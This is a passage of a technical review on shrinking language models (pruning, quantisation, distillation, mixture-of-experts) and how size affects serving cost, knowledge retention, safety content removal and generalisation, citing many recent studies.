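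The simple tasks probably provide the intermediate steps. A network that can already compute the four small answers only has to combine four values, while one that can't has to learn a rule that involves 16 bits at once. Networks with two hidden layers, which can compute the small answers in one layer and combine them in the next, learned much faster than networks with one. But broad training also helped networks with a single hidden layer, so this can't be the whole explanation.

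Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and note that developers can train many specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars, without a broad text corpus. The experiment shows that leaving out apparently irrelevant data can make a skill practically unlearnable, but not how often this happens with real text. If it is common, a developer who wants a narrow model may have to train a broad one first and trim it.

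### Why skills are hard to cut out

Trimming would be simple if each skill had its own neurons. To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of these tasks, then tried to keep one combined task and remove the other. They scored each neuron by how much deleting it changed the loss on the task they wanted to keep:

$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta) - L(\theta_{-g})\right]\right|$$

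where $\theta_{-g}$ is the network without neuron $g$. They deleted the neurons with the lowest scores.

Some neurons had high scores for tasks in both families. Michaud and colleagues pruned as far as they could while still being able to restore the wanted task, but a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted task too. In other networks, trained the same way from different random starting weights, pruning removed the unwanted task completely. A developer would therefore need to test each network to know whether the method had worked.

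Additional training before pruning solved the problem in these small networks. Michaud and colleagues trained only on the wanted task and added a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\sum_g\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains all the weights into and out of one neuron. The penalty pushes all the weights of an unneeded neuron towards zero together, so the wanted skill ends up in fewer neurons. The researchers couldn't recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning in the network they examined after this training.

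Later experiments compared ways of making narrow models on more realistic tasks. The first task was to recognise handwritten even digits with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning a larger network achieved this with fewer neurons and less data than distillation or training from scratch. Only pruning consistently reached the required accuracy with fewer than 25 neurons.

The second task was predicting Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and retrained it on Python files. For comparison, they trained new networks on similar files, either directly or by distillation from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The pruned models needed much less new data to reach the same loss as new networks of the same size, which agrees with Nvidia's result on a different family of models. But the comparison excludes the data used to pretrain Llama-3.2-1B, and Michaud and colleagues call the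 finding tentative because they didn't tune the training settings for each network.

Pruning random parts of Llama-3.2-1B damaged it more at first than pruning by importance, but after enough retraining it predicted Python about as well. With half of its neurons and a fifth of its hidden-state dimensions removed, the model regained its original loss either way. This suggests that the model has no separate set of Python neurons, although inaccurate importance scores may also explain the result. Michaud and colleagues estimated the scores from gradients to save compute, and for hidden-state dimensions the estimates barely correlated with the true effect of deletion.

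The experiment did not test what the pruned language models could still do outside Python, so it is evidence that pruning can produce cheaper specialised models, but not that those models are safer. The paper also leaves open whether a large model's ability consists of many separate skills that a developer could transfer, or of one general procedure. If it is one general procedure, a narrow model as strong as a general one might be hard to build.

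### Storing weights in fewer bits

Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. A common method divides the weights into groups of about 128 that share a scale $s$. It replaces each weight $w$ with

$$\hat w = s\cdot\mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

and stores only the rounded integer and the scale. With 4 bits, the integers can run from −7 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.70, the scale is 0.10. A weight of −0.31 becomes the integer −3, which the model reads back as −0.30, and a weight of 0.04 becomes zero. One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight were 2.10, the scale would be 0.30, and a weight of 0.12 would also become zero.

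More careful methods take account of how the model uses the weights. GPTQ, which the experiments below use, runs sample text through each layer and chooses the rounded matrix $\hat W$ to keep the layer's output close to the original. For inputs $X$, it tries to minimise

$$\left\|XW^{\top} - X\hat W^{\top}\right\|^2$$

### Quantising overtrained models

Small models may tolerate this rounding less well if developers have trained them for a long time. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then quantised them. The resulting increase in loss followed

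$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-P/\gamma}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, $P$ is the number of bits per weight, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The two exponents were similar, so the damage depended mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. For some models, additional pretraining eventually made the quantised version worse, because the damage from rounding grew faster than the original loss fell.

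Quantisation does more damage to models trained on more text. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model that is cheap to run, because overtraining is a standard way to improve small models. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on more text packs more information into its weights, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports the same trend but attributes it to the weights barely changing late in training, so that rounding can shift them further than any recent update did.

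Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that the learning rate is mostly responsible for the rise in quantisation error. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of training, so models trained for different lengths can also differ in their learning rates. The researchers quantised hundreds of saved versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. Its quantisation error rose early in that period, stayed roughly level for the rest of it, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

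They also trained a 160-million-parameter model and ended its training at several points between about 12 and 100 billion tokens, reducing the learning rate each time. The quantisation error was similar at every length, although the longest run used over 600 tokens per parameter. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with a different learning-rate schedule, the damage from quantisation no longer grew with more text at 160 million parameters, and at 70 million it still grew, but more slowly.

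Lowering the learning rate seems to leave the model in a region where the loss has higher curvature, so a small change to the weights does more harm. It also lowers the loss of the unquantised model, so developers can't simply skip this step. But Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that a higher learning rate could reduce the damage from quantisation while keeping the loss before quantisation similar. Averaging the weights from several points in training also helped.

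Quantisation often harms heavily trained models more, but the better evidence now is that the training schedule causes much of the difference. Results from large models make Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' case for this stronger than the earlier experiments alone did. However, they measured average losses and average scores on 12 benchmarks, which would not show whether a better schedule also protects rare facts.

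### Whether shrinking removes a chosen subject

The importance scores in common use seem to have little influence on what a model loses first, so developers may not be able to protect useful knowledge and sacrifice dangerous knowledge by choosing between them. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* compares random damage, such as adding noise to the weights, with three methods that use sample text to decide what to change: two pruning methods and GPTQ. Within a model, the order in which tasks failed under these three methods had a median correlation of 0.875 with the order under random damage.

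How well an individual fact survived random damage also predicted how well it survived compression, with median correlations of 0.58 to 0.71. A developer could therefore roughly forecast what compression will remove by randomly damaging a copy of the model. But this means the outcome depends largely on what the original model learned well, which the developer can no longer choose.

These experiments didn't include retraining, which may matter more than the score. Muralidharan and colleagues made one version of Minitron 8B by pruning an earlier checkpoint of Nemotron-4 and retraining it on both ordinary web text and cleaner text. They made another by pruning the final checkpoint and retraining it only on the cleaner text. The second version got 61.9% on MMLU and the first got 54.7%, while their HellaSwag scores were almost equal. The difference in retraining text may not explain the whole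 MMLU gap, because the two versions also started from different checkpoints.

If the retraining text covers a dangerous subject, distillation from the teacher will help restore the model's knowledge of it. A developer could leave the subject out, but the surviving weights may still contain much of what the model needs to relearn it. In some of Michaud and colleagues' networks, the unwanted task came back this way. Nvidia's pruned model also recovered much faster than an untrained network could learn, and an attacker with suitable text might benefit from the same head start. Neither experiment tested dangerous knowledge, but both suggest that pruning alone would resist tampering poorly.

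Quantisation is even less selective because it rounds every weight. Distillation into a new network can remove a subject, but only if the developer first suppresses it in the teacher, as Lee and colleagues did, or keeps it out of the distillation text.

A strict answer format can also make compressed models seem more damaged than they are. In cases where damaged models failed an item that required them to write the answer twice in a set template, they still gave the right answer 69% of the time when asked for it plainly.

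## What a smaller model saves in use

Compressing a large model or training a small one reduces the computation and memory needed for each token. The saving per completed task can be much smaller, because a weaker model may need more tokens or fail more often.

### What one token costs

A model performs about $2N$ operations per token, where $N$ is the number of active parameters. A dense model with 8 billion parameters therefore performs about 16 billion operations per token, and one with 70 billion performs about 140 billion, or 8.75 times as many.

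The chip also has to read the weights from memory. Each second, Nvidia's H100 can perform roughly 1,000 trillion operations and read roughly 3 trillion bytes. At 16 bits per parameter, the smaller model's weights take up 16 gigabytes, so reading them takes about 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.02 milliseconds. A chip that generates text for one user therefore leaves its arithmetic units idle nearly all the time. Providers avoid much of this waste by serving many users at once, because reading the weights once can produce a token for each user.

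Input tokens cost less than output tokens because a model can process a whole prompt in one pass but has to generate its answer one token at a time. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* estimates that chips typically reach 40% to 60% of peak speed in training and close to that when processing prompts, but may reach only about 1% when generating output.

Long contexts add to the memory traffic. The model stores some intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. A model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer at 16 bits needs 131 kilobytes per token, so a context of 100,000 tokens takes up 13 gigabytes, almost as much as the weights of the smaller model. When a server handles many users at once, it can read the weights once for all of them, but it usually has to read each user's stored results separately because their contexts differ.

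Content removal alone saves nothing here, because it leaves the model the same size.

### Paying for training through use

A small model needs more training text to reach the same loss as a large one, so it can cost more to train. The compute over its whole life is

$$C = 6ND + 2NT$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $T$ is the number of tokens the model processes for users, including their prompts. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* finds the model size that minimises this sum for a given loss. A developer who wants the quality of a standard 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens could save 17% by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. But the developer has to estimate $T$ before training begins.

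Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, is a useful test case. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, its loss is 0.247 above that of a perfect predictor. An 8-billion-parameter model loses 0.175 through its limited size alone. To match Chinchilla, it can lose only 0.072 more through limited text:

$$\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}} = 0.072$$

This gives about 26 trillion training tokens.

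| Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Operations per served token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 140 billion |
| 8 billion | 26 trillion | 12.4 × 10²³ | 16 billion |

The smaller model takes $6.54\times10^{23}$ more operations to train and saves 124 billion on every token it serves. It breaks even after

$$T = \frac{6.54\times10^{23}}{1.24\times10^{11}} \approx 5.3\text{ trillion tokens}$$

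At 10 billion tokens a day, that would take about a year and a half.

However, this result depends on constants that were wrong. With the constants corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues, the smaller model's loss levels off at 1.99 however much text it is trained on, while Chinchilla reaches 1.97. The smaller model also falls just short of matching Chinchilla under the fit that *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* made to all its training runs. The example needs over 3,000 training tokens per parameter, but that paper tested no more than 1,000 in models larger than 150 million parameters. It also found that scaling laws fitted at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimate the benefit of so much extra text.

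A less extreme reduction in size is easier to justify. With the corrected constants, a 30-billion-parameter model would match Chinchilla's loss after 5 trillion training tokens. The compute it saves in use would offset its extra training compute after about 3.9 trillion served tokens.

Measured in money, the break-even point could come much sooner, because each operation costs more when chips are mostly idle. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* compares a model of Chinchilla's size and training with the best alternatives of equal quality, assuming 2 trillion served tokens. Chinchilla takes only 1.3% more operations than the alternative with the least compute, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one. This assumes that chips run at 50% of peak speed in training and 1% when generating output. At those speeds, if an operation at peak speed costs the same in training as in generating output, the 30-billion-parameter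 model would break even after about 78 billion output tokens. A provider that serves many users at once would use its chips more fully, so it would break even later.

Two models with equal loss can also differ in what they know, because rare facts hardly affect the average loss. In Li's fit of fact recall to model size, a typical 8-billion-parameter model scores about 15 percentage points below a 70-billion-parameter one on his questions. A developer who chooses the smaller model for its running cost should expect it to know fewer rare facts, even if the two models have the same loss.

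### Low computation with a large memory

A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token.

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a recent example. Its weights became public on 29 October 2026. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the model has 128 experts, four of which work at each step along with one shared expert. Mistral (2026) gives its size as 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active. The earlier figure of 49 billion active parameters in Gerke's *Large 4* dates from the preview version.

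Mistral Large 4 performs about 104 billion operations per token, a quarter fewer than an ordinary model with 70 billion parameters. An ordinary model with 1.05 trillion parameters would need 2.1 trillion operations. But the hardware still has to hold all of Large 4's parameters. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that a version with weights quantised to 4 bits takes up about 610 gigabytes and needs four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre chips. A 70-billion-parameter model at the same precision would take up about 35 gigabytes. Outside developers have compressed Large 4 to as little as 233 gigabytes, but Lautier found no public measurement of how this affects its performance.

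Serving many users also increases memory traffic, because their tokens activate different experts. If the router sent each token to 4 of 128 experts at random, 100 simultaneous tokens would use about 96% of the experts. The chips would then read nearly all the weights at every step, and the provider would need many more users to spread the cost.

This may be why ordinary models remain competitive for easier work. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Ordinary models were the cheapest at low scores, while mixture-of-experts models were usually cheaper at higher ones. The mixture-of-experts models also tended to be newer, so their design may not explain the whole difference.

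Large 4's design suits someone who wants cheap answers and broad knowledge from a data centre, because fact storage depends mostly on total parameters. It is much less useful on a laptop, where memory is the main limit.

### Using the saving for more attempts

A developer can spend a small model's saving on several attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

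$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with an average success rate of 20% might have a 20% chance of solving each problem, in which case eight attempts at each would solve 83% of them. Or it might always solve the same fifth of the problems and never solve the rest, so extra attempts would achieve nothing. Real problem sets fall somewhere in between.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added repeated attempts to the scaling law:

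$$L(N,D,k) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

Here $L$ measures failure on a task after $k$ attempts, and the constants $G$ and $\gamma$ describe how quickly further attempts reduce it. With a budget of $C_{\text{inf}}$ operations for each token position across all attempts, a model can make

$$k = \frac{C_{\text{inf}}}{2N}$$

attempts. Halving the model's size therefore doubles the number of attempts. They fitted this law, and another that predicts success rates directly, to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Both favoured models much smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends, trained on far more text.

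They then compared models trained with the same compute, giving each the same budget for answering. The table compares the best overtrained model with the best one trained close to the Chinchilla ratio. The budget determines how many attempts each model gets.

| Task | Overtrained model | Attempts | Chinchilla-style model | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million) | 27 | 27.3% (455 million) | 2 |
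| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 27 | 18.4% (901 million) | 1 |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 12 | 5.8% (901 million) | 1 |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37 million) | 27 | 1.1% (901 million) | 1 |

The overtrained models also scored higher on the other four tasks, and on the three tasks where Roberts and colleagues retested them after fine-tuning. But these scores count a problem as solved if any attempt is right. A programmer can run tests to find the version that works, but someone who gets twelve different answers to a factual question usually can't tell which one to believe. The models were also tiny by current standards. The experiments covered repeated short answers, so they don't show whether a small model gains as much from one long chain of reasoning.

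### From tokens to completed tasks

The running cost that matters to a user is the cost of a completed task. If a model uses $n$ tokens per attempt, each token costs $c$, and a fraction $s$ of attempts succeed, the average cost of a success is

$$\frac{cn}{s}$$

This assumes that the user can recognise failures for free and keep trying until one attempt works. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model uses three times as many tokens as a 70-billion-parameter model and succeeds half as often:

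| | 70 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 140 billion | 16 billion |
| Tokens per attempt | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Success rate | 80% | 40% |
| Operations per completed task | 700 trillion | 480 trillion |

The small model is still cheaper, but its advantage has fallen from a factor of 8.75 to about 1.5. The remaining advantage may disappear if a person has to check every attempt, because the small model makes twice as many attempts per success.

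Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that harder tasks often need more steps, and that training models to reason has helped largely by letting them use longer outputs productively. A small model may therefore need a long answer to solve a difficult task, and shortening that answer could lower its success rate.

Looking facts up adds input tokens. Suppose the large model answers a 100-token question from memory in 200 tokens, while the small one needs 5,000 tokens of retrieved text to answer equally well. The small model then performs about twice as many operations as the large one. But Mistral, for example, charges less for input than for output, at $0.70 and $2.10 per million tokens for Large 4. If the same price ratio applied to both models, and prices were proportional to model size, the two answers would cost about the same. Retrieval is therefore cheap for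 one short passage but expensive when the model has to read several documents.

Agents, which work through a task in many steps, process even more input, because each step usually includes the history of the previous ones. Providers often store the processed history and charge less for using it again; for Large 4, the discount is 90%. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured how this affects the cost of fixing software bugs, using the list prices of the open-weight model Kimi K3:

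| | New input | Stored input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, low reasoning effort | 6.6% | 89.9% | 3.6% |
| Tokens, maximum effort | 3.1% | 94.4% | 2.5% |
| Spending, low effort | 19.6% | 26.8% | 53.6% |
| Spending, maximum effort | 12.3% | 37.6% | 50.0% |

Output made up at most 3.6% of the tokens but at least half of the spending. Even with the discount, the growing history accounted for more than a third of the bill at maximum effort. If a small model took many extra steps, each one would add another charge for that history.

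Lower effort can also make a solution cost more, because more attempts fail. On one bug, the model working from the original report solved the problem 47% of the time at low effort, compared with 99% at high or maximum effort. Low effort would save money on that bug only if each attempt cost less than about half as much as one at higher effort. Most of the other bugs were easy enough that lowering the effort hardly changed the success rate.

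### Running a safety classifier

A developer who leaves dangerous knowledge in a model may also have to run classifiers that check its prompts and answers. A separate classifier with $N_c$ parameters adds about $2N_c$ operations for each token it processes. A 700-million-parameter classifier would add 1% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model, but almost 9% to that of an 8-billion-parameter model.

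The classifier's share of the actual cost would probably be lower, because a classifier can read a prompt in one pass, which uses the chip efficiently. It would be higher if the classifier reread the whole answer each time the main model added a few tokens. Classifiers that use the main model's own activations can avoid most of the extra computation.

Content removal could reduce running costs by letting the developer do without a classifier, if the removal were reliable enough. This would also avoid the failed tasks that occur when a classifier blocks harmless requests by mistake.

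### Measured prices

Gundlach and colleagues combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. This gave them the cost of a whole test run, including reasoning tokens and wrong answers. They then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell among models that offered the best combinations of score and price:

| Benchmark | Annual fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
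|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, science | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME, competition mathematics | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 |

Because the comparison holds the score fixed, the cost per correct answer falls at the same rate as the price. The result for software, which is closest to everyday work, is too uncertain to rule out a rise in cost. On GPQA-Diamond, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores, but only 1.7 for the lowest.

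Over the same period, running the best available model became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, depending on the benchmark. The two trends are compatible because the best models used more computation to reach higher scores. If the price per token fell to a tenth but a better score took a hundred times as much computation, the bill would still rise tenfold.

Smaller models explain only part of the fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models separately, since competition leaves little room for a markup on them, and then adjusted for cheaper hardware. They attribute the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms, broadly defined to include distillation, better training data and mixture-of-experts designs. They didn't estimate how much of it came from reducing model size.

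Prices across the wider market have fallen more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a main estimate that the price per token for models of equal measured capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year, so nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price. The size of the estimated fall depends on which benchmarks define capability.

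Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen. Three versions of the calculation, covering different months, gave results ranging from a 38% annual fall to more than a doubling, and every interval included zero change. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so the calculation couldn't account for changes in how many tokens a model used. Zhu withdrew the per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper.

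Epoch AI estimates a much larger fall in price, 13-fold each year. Zhu explains that this estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance since 2023, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models on that frontier, so they can't confirm or refute the estimate. Epoch AI's figure is more relevant to a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu's per-token index is more relevant to the market as a whole.

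For work that people would otherwise do, reliability may matter more than either trend. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that current leading models complete tasks for roughly 3% of the human cost, at the task length where they succeed half the time. If a task costs $100 when a person does it and $3 when a large model attempts it, a model 8.75 times cheaper would save $2.66 per attempt. If a person has to redo each failed task, a success rate 2.7 percentage points lower than the large model's would cancel that saving.

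## How well smaller models generalise

A smaller model may do well on the tasks its developer tested and still fail on others. "Generalisation" covers at least four abilities, and reducing a model's size doesn't affect them all equally.

A model that sorts complaints for a bank may need to generalise in four ways. A new complaint much like the ones it trained on is an unseen example of a familiar task. A complaint full of slang, or in Portuguese, is a shifted input. If a manager describes a new set of categories in the prompt, the model has to learn a new task without any change to its weights. If the bank fine-tunes the model on its own records, the model has to adapt to the new work without losing its other abilities.

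Content removal can also hurt generalisation, as when filtering out medicine made models worse at biology.

### Unseen examples of a familiar task

*Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines how many parameters a network needs to work out facts that its training data imply but never state. The researchers trained networks on knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts that each link two entities by a relation. For example, if Ana is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, these facts imply that Ana is Carla's grandmother. The researchers withheld some of the implied facts and tested whether the network could pick the right entity from ten options without writing out any reasoning, which they call implicit reasoning.

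One of their graphs, FB15K-237, contains 310,116 real facts about 14,505 entities. They replaced the names with random numbers so that the network couldn't use the words as clues. Larger networks had lower loss on the training facts. When training was long, the loss on the withheld facts fell with network size up to a point and then rose, so the largest network was not the best at predicting them.

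The rise in error came from overfitting, where a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Larger networks could match the best result if training stopped early enough. Beyond a certain size, adding parameters no longer improved results, but it worsened them only when training went on too long.

To predict that size, Wang and colleagues measured how hard it is to find one's way around a graph:

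$$H(G) = N_e\,(\log\lambda + H_r)$$

In a walk that moves from entity to entity along the facts as unpredictably as the graph allows, $\log\lambda$ measures the uncertainty about the next entity at each step, and $H_r$ measures the uncertainty about the relation that leads there. $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which entities are linked, and $N_e$ is the number of entities. A large graph with many possible routes has a high graph search entropy, $H$.

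They then generated artificial graphs and looked for the smallest network that reached the best loss on each. That network's size grew by about 124 parameters for each extra bit of entropy, or 0.008 bits per parameter. A linear fit explained 85% of the variation in network size and closely predicted the best size for FB15K-237. Adding facts or kinds of relation required a larger network, but adding logical rules made little difference.

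Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks could store about 2 bits per parameter, 250 times the figure for graph search entropy. Their figure measures the information in the facts, while graph search entropy measures the difficulty of moving between them, so the ratio doesn't mean that reasoning takes 250 times as many parameters as memorising. Wang and colleagues make the same point, though they also think reasoning over facts is much harder than storing them.

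The estimate probably doesn't carry over directly to ordinary language models. Random numbers have no meanings that a network could use to group similar entities, so Wang and colleagues expect real text to need no more parameters than their law predicts, and perhaps fewer. Training was also very repetitive, since 10,000 steps of 1,024 facts each would take a network through FB15K-237 about 33 times. Overfitting is less likely in a model that sees most of its text only once or twice.

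Still, the result is encouraging for small models. For a fixed body of knowledge, adding parameters beyond a certain size didn't improve inference on new examples. But the withheld facts followed the same rules as the training facts, so the experiment didn't test generalisation to unfamiliar kinds of problem.

### Shifted inputs

A model copes better with a shifted input if it processes the new version with the same internal machinery as the old one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic looked for such sharing between languages. They broke the models' activations into interpretable features, then recorded which ones were active for the same paragraph in English, French and Chinese. For two versions of a paragraph with sets of active features $A$ and $B$, the overlap is

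$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If 60 features are active for the English version, 50 for the French and 30 for both, the overlap is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference was especially clear for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were more specific to each language. A model with shared features can learn something from English text and use it in Chinese, while without them it may have to learn the same thing twice.

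The researchers also found that some features that helped Haiku add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 were active when it predicted the publication year of a journal volume. The researchers did not compare models of different sizes on this, so it isn't evidence that larger models share more features across contexts. The result on languages comes from only two models and measures features rather than correct answers. The language result gives a plausible reason for larger models to handle shifted inputs better, but it doesn't show how much better they are.

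Pruning experiments test performance more directly, though mostly on older networks. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2023) compared compressed versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, with the original. The compressed versions did about as well as the original on data like their training data, but significantly worse on data that differed from it. They relied too much on shortcuts. For example, a model may learn that one sentence follows from another if they share most of their words. That rule often works, but it fails on "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog".

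Results for image classifiers are mixed. *Lost in Pruning* (2021) reports that the share of a network that researchers could remove without harm varied significantly between tests, so ordinary test accuracy was a poor guide to performance on noisy or unfamiliar images. But *A Winning Hand* (2021) found that some pruning methods produced networks with similar accuracy to the originals and equal or better robustness. Having fewer weights therefore doesn't always make a network less robust. These experiments don't show how much robustness a current language model would lose, so a developer who prunes one should also test it on noisy or unfamiliar inputs.

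### Supplying the missing facts

After Jin and colleagues pruned 60% of their models' weights, the models could still infer a numerical rule from examples in the prompt. More recent experiments test whether text in the prompt can make up for knowledge a small model lacks. These experiments use familiar kinds of exam question, so they show more about how well a model uses new information than about how well it learns entirely new tasks.

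Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, answer difficult science questions. From its reasoning they extracted general facts, without details of the question or the answer, and gave them to smaller models. They compared this with fine-tuning the smaller models on worked reasoning in mathematics and science. These are the scores on GPQA:

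| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.3% | 28.1% |
| Original model with supplied facts | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| Best reasoning-tuned version, no supplied facts | 41.6% | 39.4% |
| Best reasoning-tuned version with supplied facts | 54.5% | 54.7% |

Adding the facts to the prompt helped more than reasoning training did, and doing both helped most. Facts taken from the small models' own reasoning made almost no difference, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the gain.

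Li and colleagues call the gain from supplied facts an upper bound. The facts came from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and a small model wouldn't have those solutions in practice. Choosing the five relevant facts out of thousands is a large part of solving a science question, and DeepSeek-R1 had already done that part.

Some of the facts that seem to be missing may still be in the weights. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on mathematics alone and extracted the facts it then used on science questions. The original Qwen could recall 72% of these facts when asked about them directly, about the same as the fine-tuned version. Yet putting them in the prompt raised the original's score on another exam benchmark from 59.0% to 63.7%. The original had stored most of the facts but hadn't used them to answer the questions. Training a model to reason at length can therefore recover some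 knowledge without adding parameters.

Retrieval is closer to what a developer could deploy. In *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran, 2026), GPT-5 wrote a collection of instructions for each of three subjects. Each instruction covered the background knowledge, a procedure and the common mistakes for a group of three similar training questions. At test time, a small model received the five instructions closest to its question. GPT-5 was not used at that stage, and the small models' weights never changed.

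The five models have nominally 2 to 4 billion parameters. The table gives their accuracy without and with the instructions:

| Model | Medicine (MedQA) | Law (MMLU) | Mathematics (MathQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 51.8% → 67.6% | 40.9% → 40.9% | 75.7% → 79.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 78.7% → 84.0% | 56.9% → 62.8% | 88.3% → 90.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 57.2% → 69.4% | 46.3% → 52.8% | 85.8% → 88.4% |
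| Gemma 4 E4B | 71.2% → 80.3% | 60.6% → 62.2% | 89.0% → 90.1% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 62.5% → 73.1% | 49.8% → 52.4% | 81.7% → 84.1% |
| GPT-5, no instructions | 94.7% | 88.9% | 90.0% |

On average, the instructions closed 35% of the gap to GPT-5 in medicine, 41% in mathematics and only 9% in law. The mathematics result is modest, because the gap was only 5.9 percentage points and a majority vote over three answers helped slightly more than the instructions did.

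The form of the text mattered a lot. Retrieved textbook passages raised the medical average by 3.9 points, compared with 10.6 for the instructions. The passages contained the deciding fact for 65% of questions, compared with 77% for the instructions, and were more than twice as likely to contain something pointing to a wrong answer. Five worked examples from GPT-5, the same five for every question, slightly lowered the average in all three subjects.

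Alkiek and colleagues also tested which kinds of help corrected wrong answers. Thinking for longer or voting over several answers fixed fewer than 7% of the questions that a model got wrong in all five attempts. In medicine, background knowledge alone fixed 20% of these questions. The procedure and the list of mistakes helped mainly on questions that the model sometimes got right.

The method works best when someone can predict the kind of question. The instructions came from each benchmark's training questions, so they covered the same types of problem as the test. When the question was hidden, models picked the right option about as often with the instructions as with textbook passages, so the instructions didn't simply give away the answers. But an assistant that has to handle any user request would need a much broader collection of instructions.

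### Small models and hints

*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller models benefit less from a hint. The study compared Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and three sizes of Gemma 4 on competition mathematics and difficult science questions.

To measure a model's chances partway through a problem, they stopped it at some point $s$ in its reasoning and had it continue several times. The value of that point is

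$$V(s) = \frac{\text{continuations that reach the right answer}}{\text{all continuations}}$$

The researchers first tested whether small models fail because they don't stop to check their work. Small models often wrote "wait" and "hmm". The researchers compared continuations after such a word with continuations in which the model could not use any of these words. Writing one of these words improved the chances of success more for larger models.

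The researchers then took reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer, cut it off partway and inserted one of three additions: a prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait, let me double-check"; relevant information from a stronger model that didn't reveal the answer; or, as a control, information meant for a different problem. The relevant information helped far more than the prompt to reconsider, and the control helped little. Larger models generally gained more from the relevant information, including in comparisons of neighbouring sizes on the same problems.

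Lee and colleagues also report that small models more often get stuck for lack of knowledge. They inferred this whenever none of a model's continuations succeeded. This test is rough because a model may fail every time for other reasons, including chance. For example, a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. The finding that information helps more than reflection is better evidence that models often fail for lack of knowledge.

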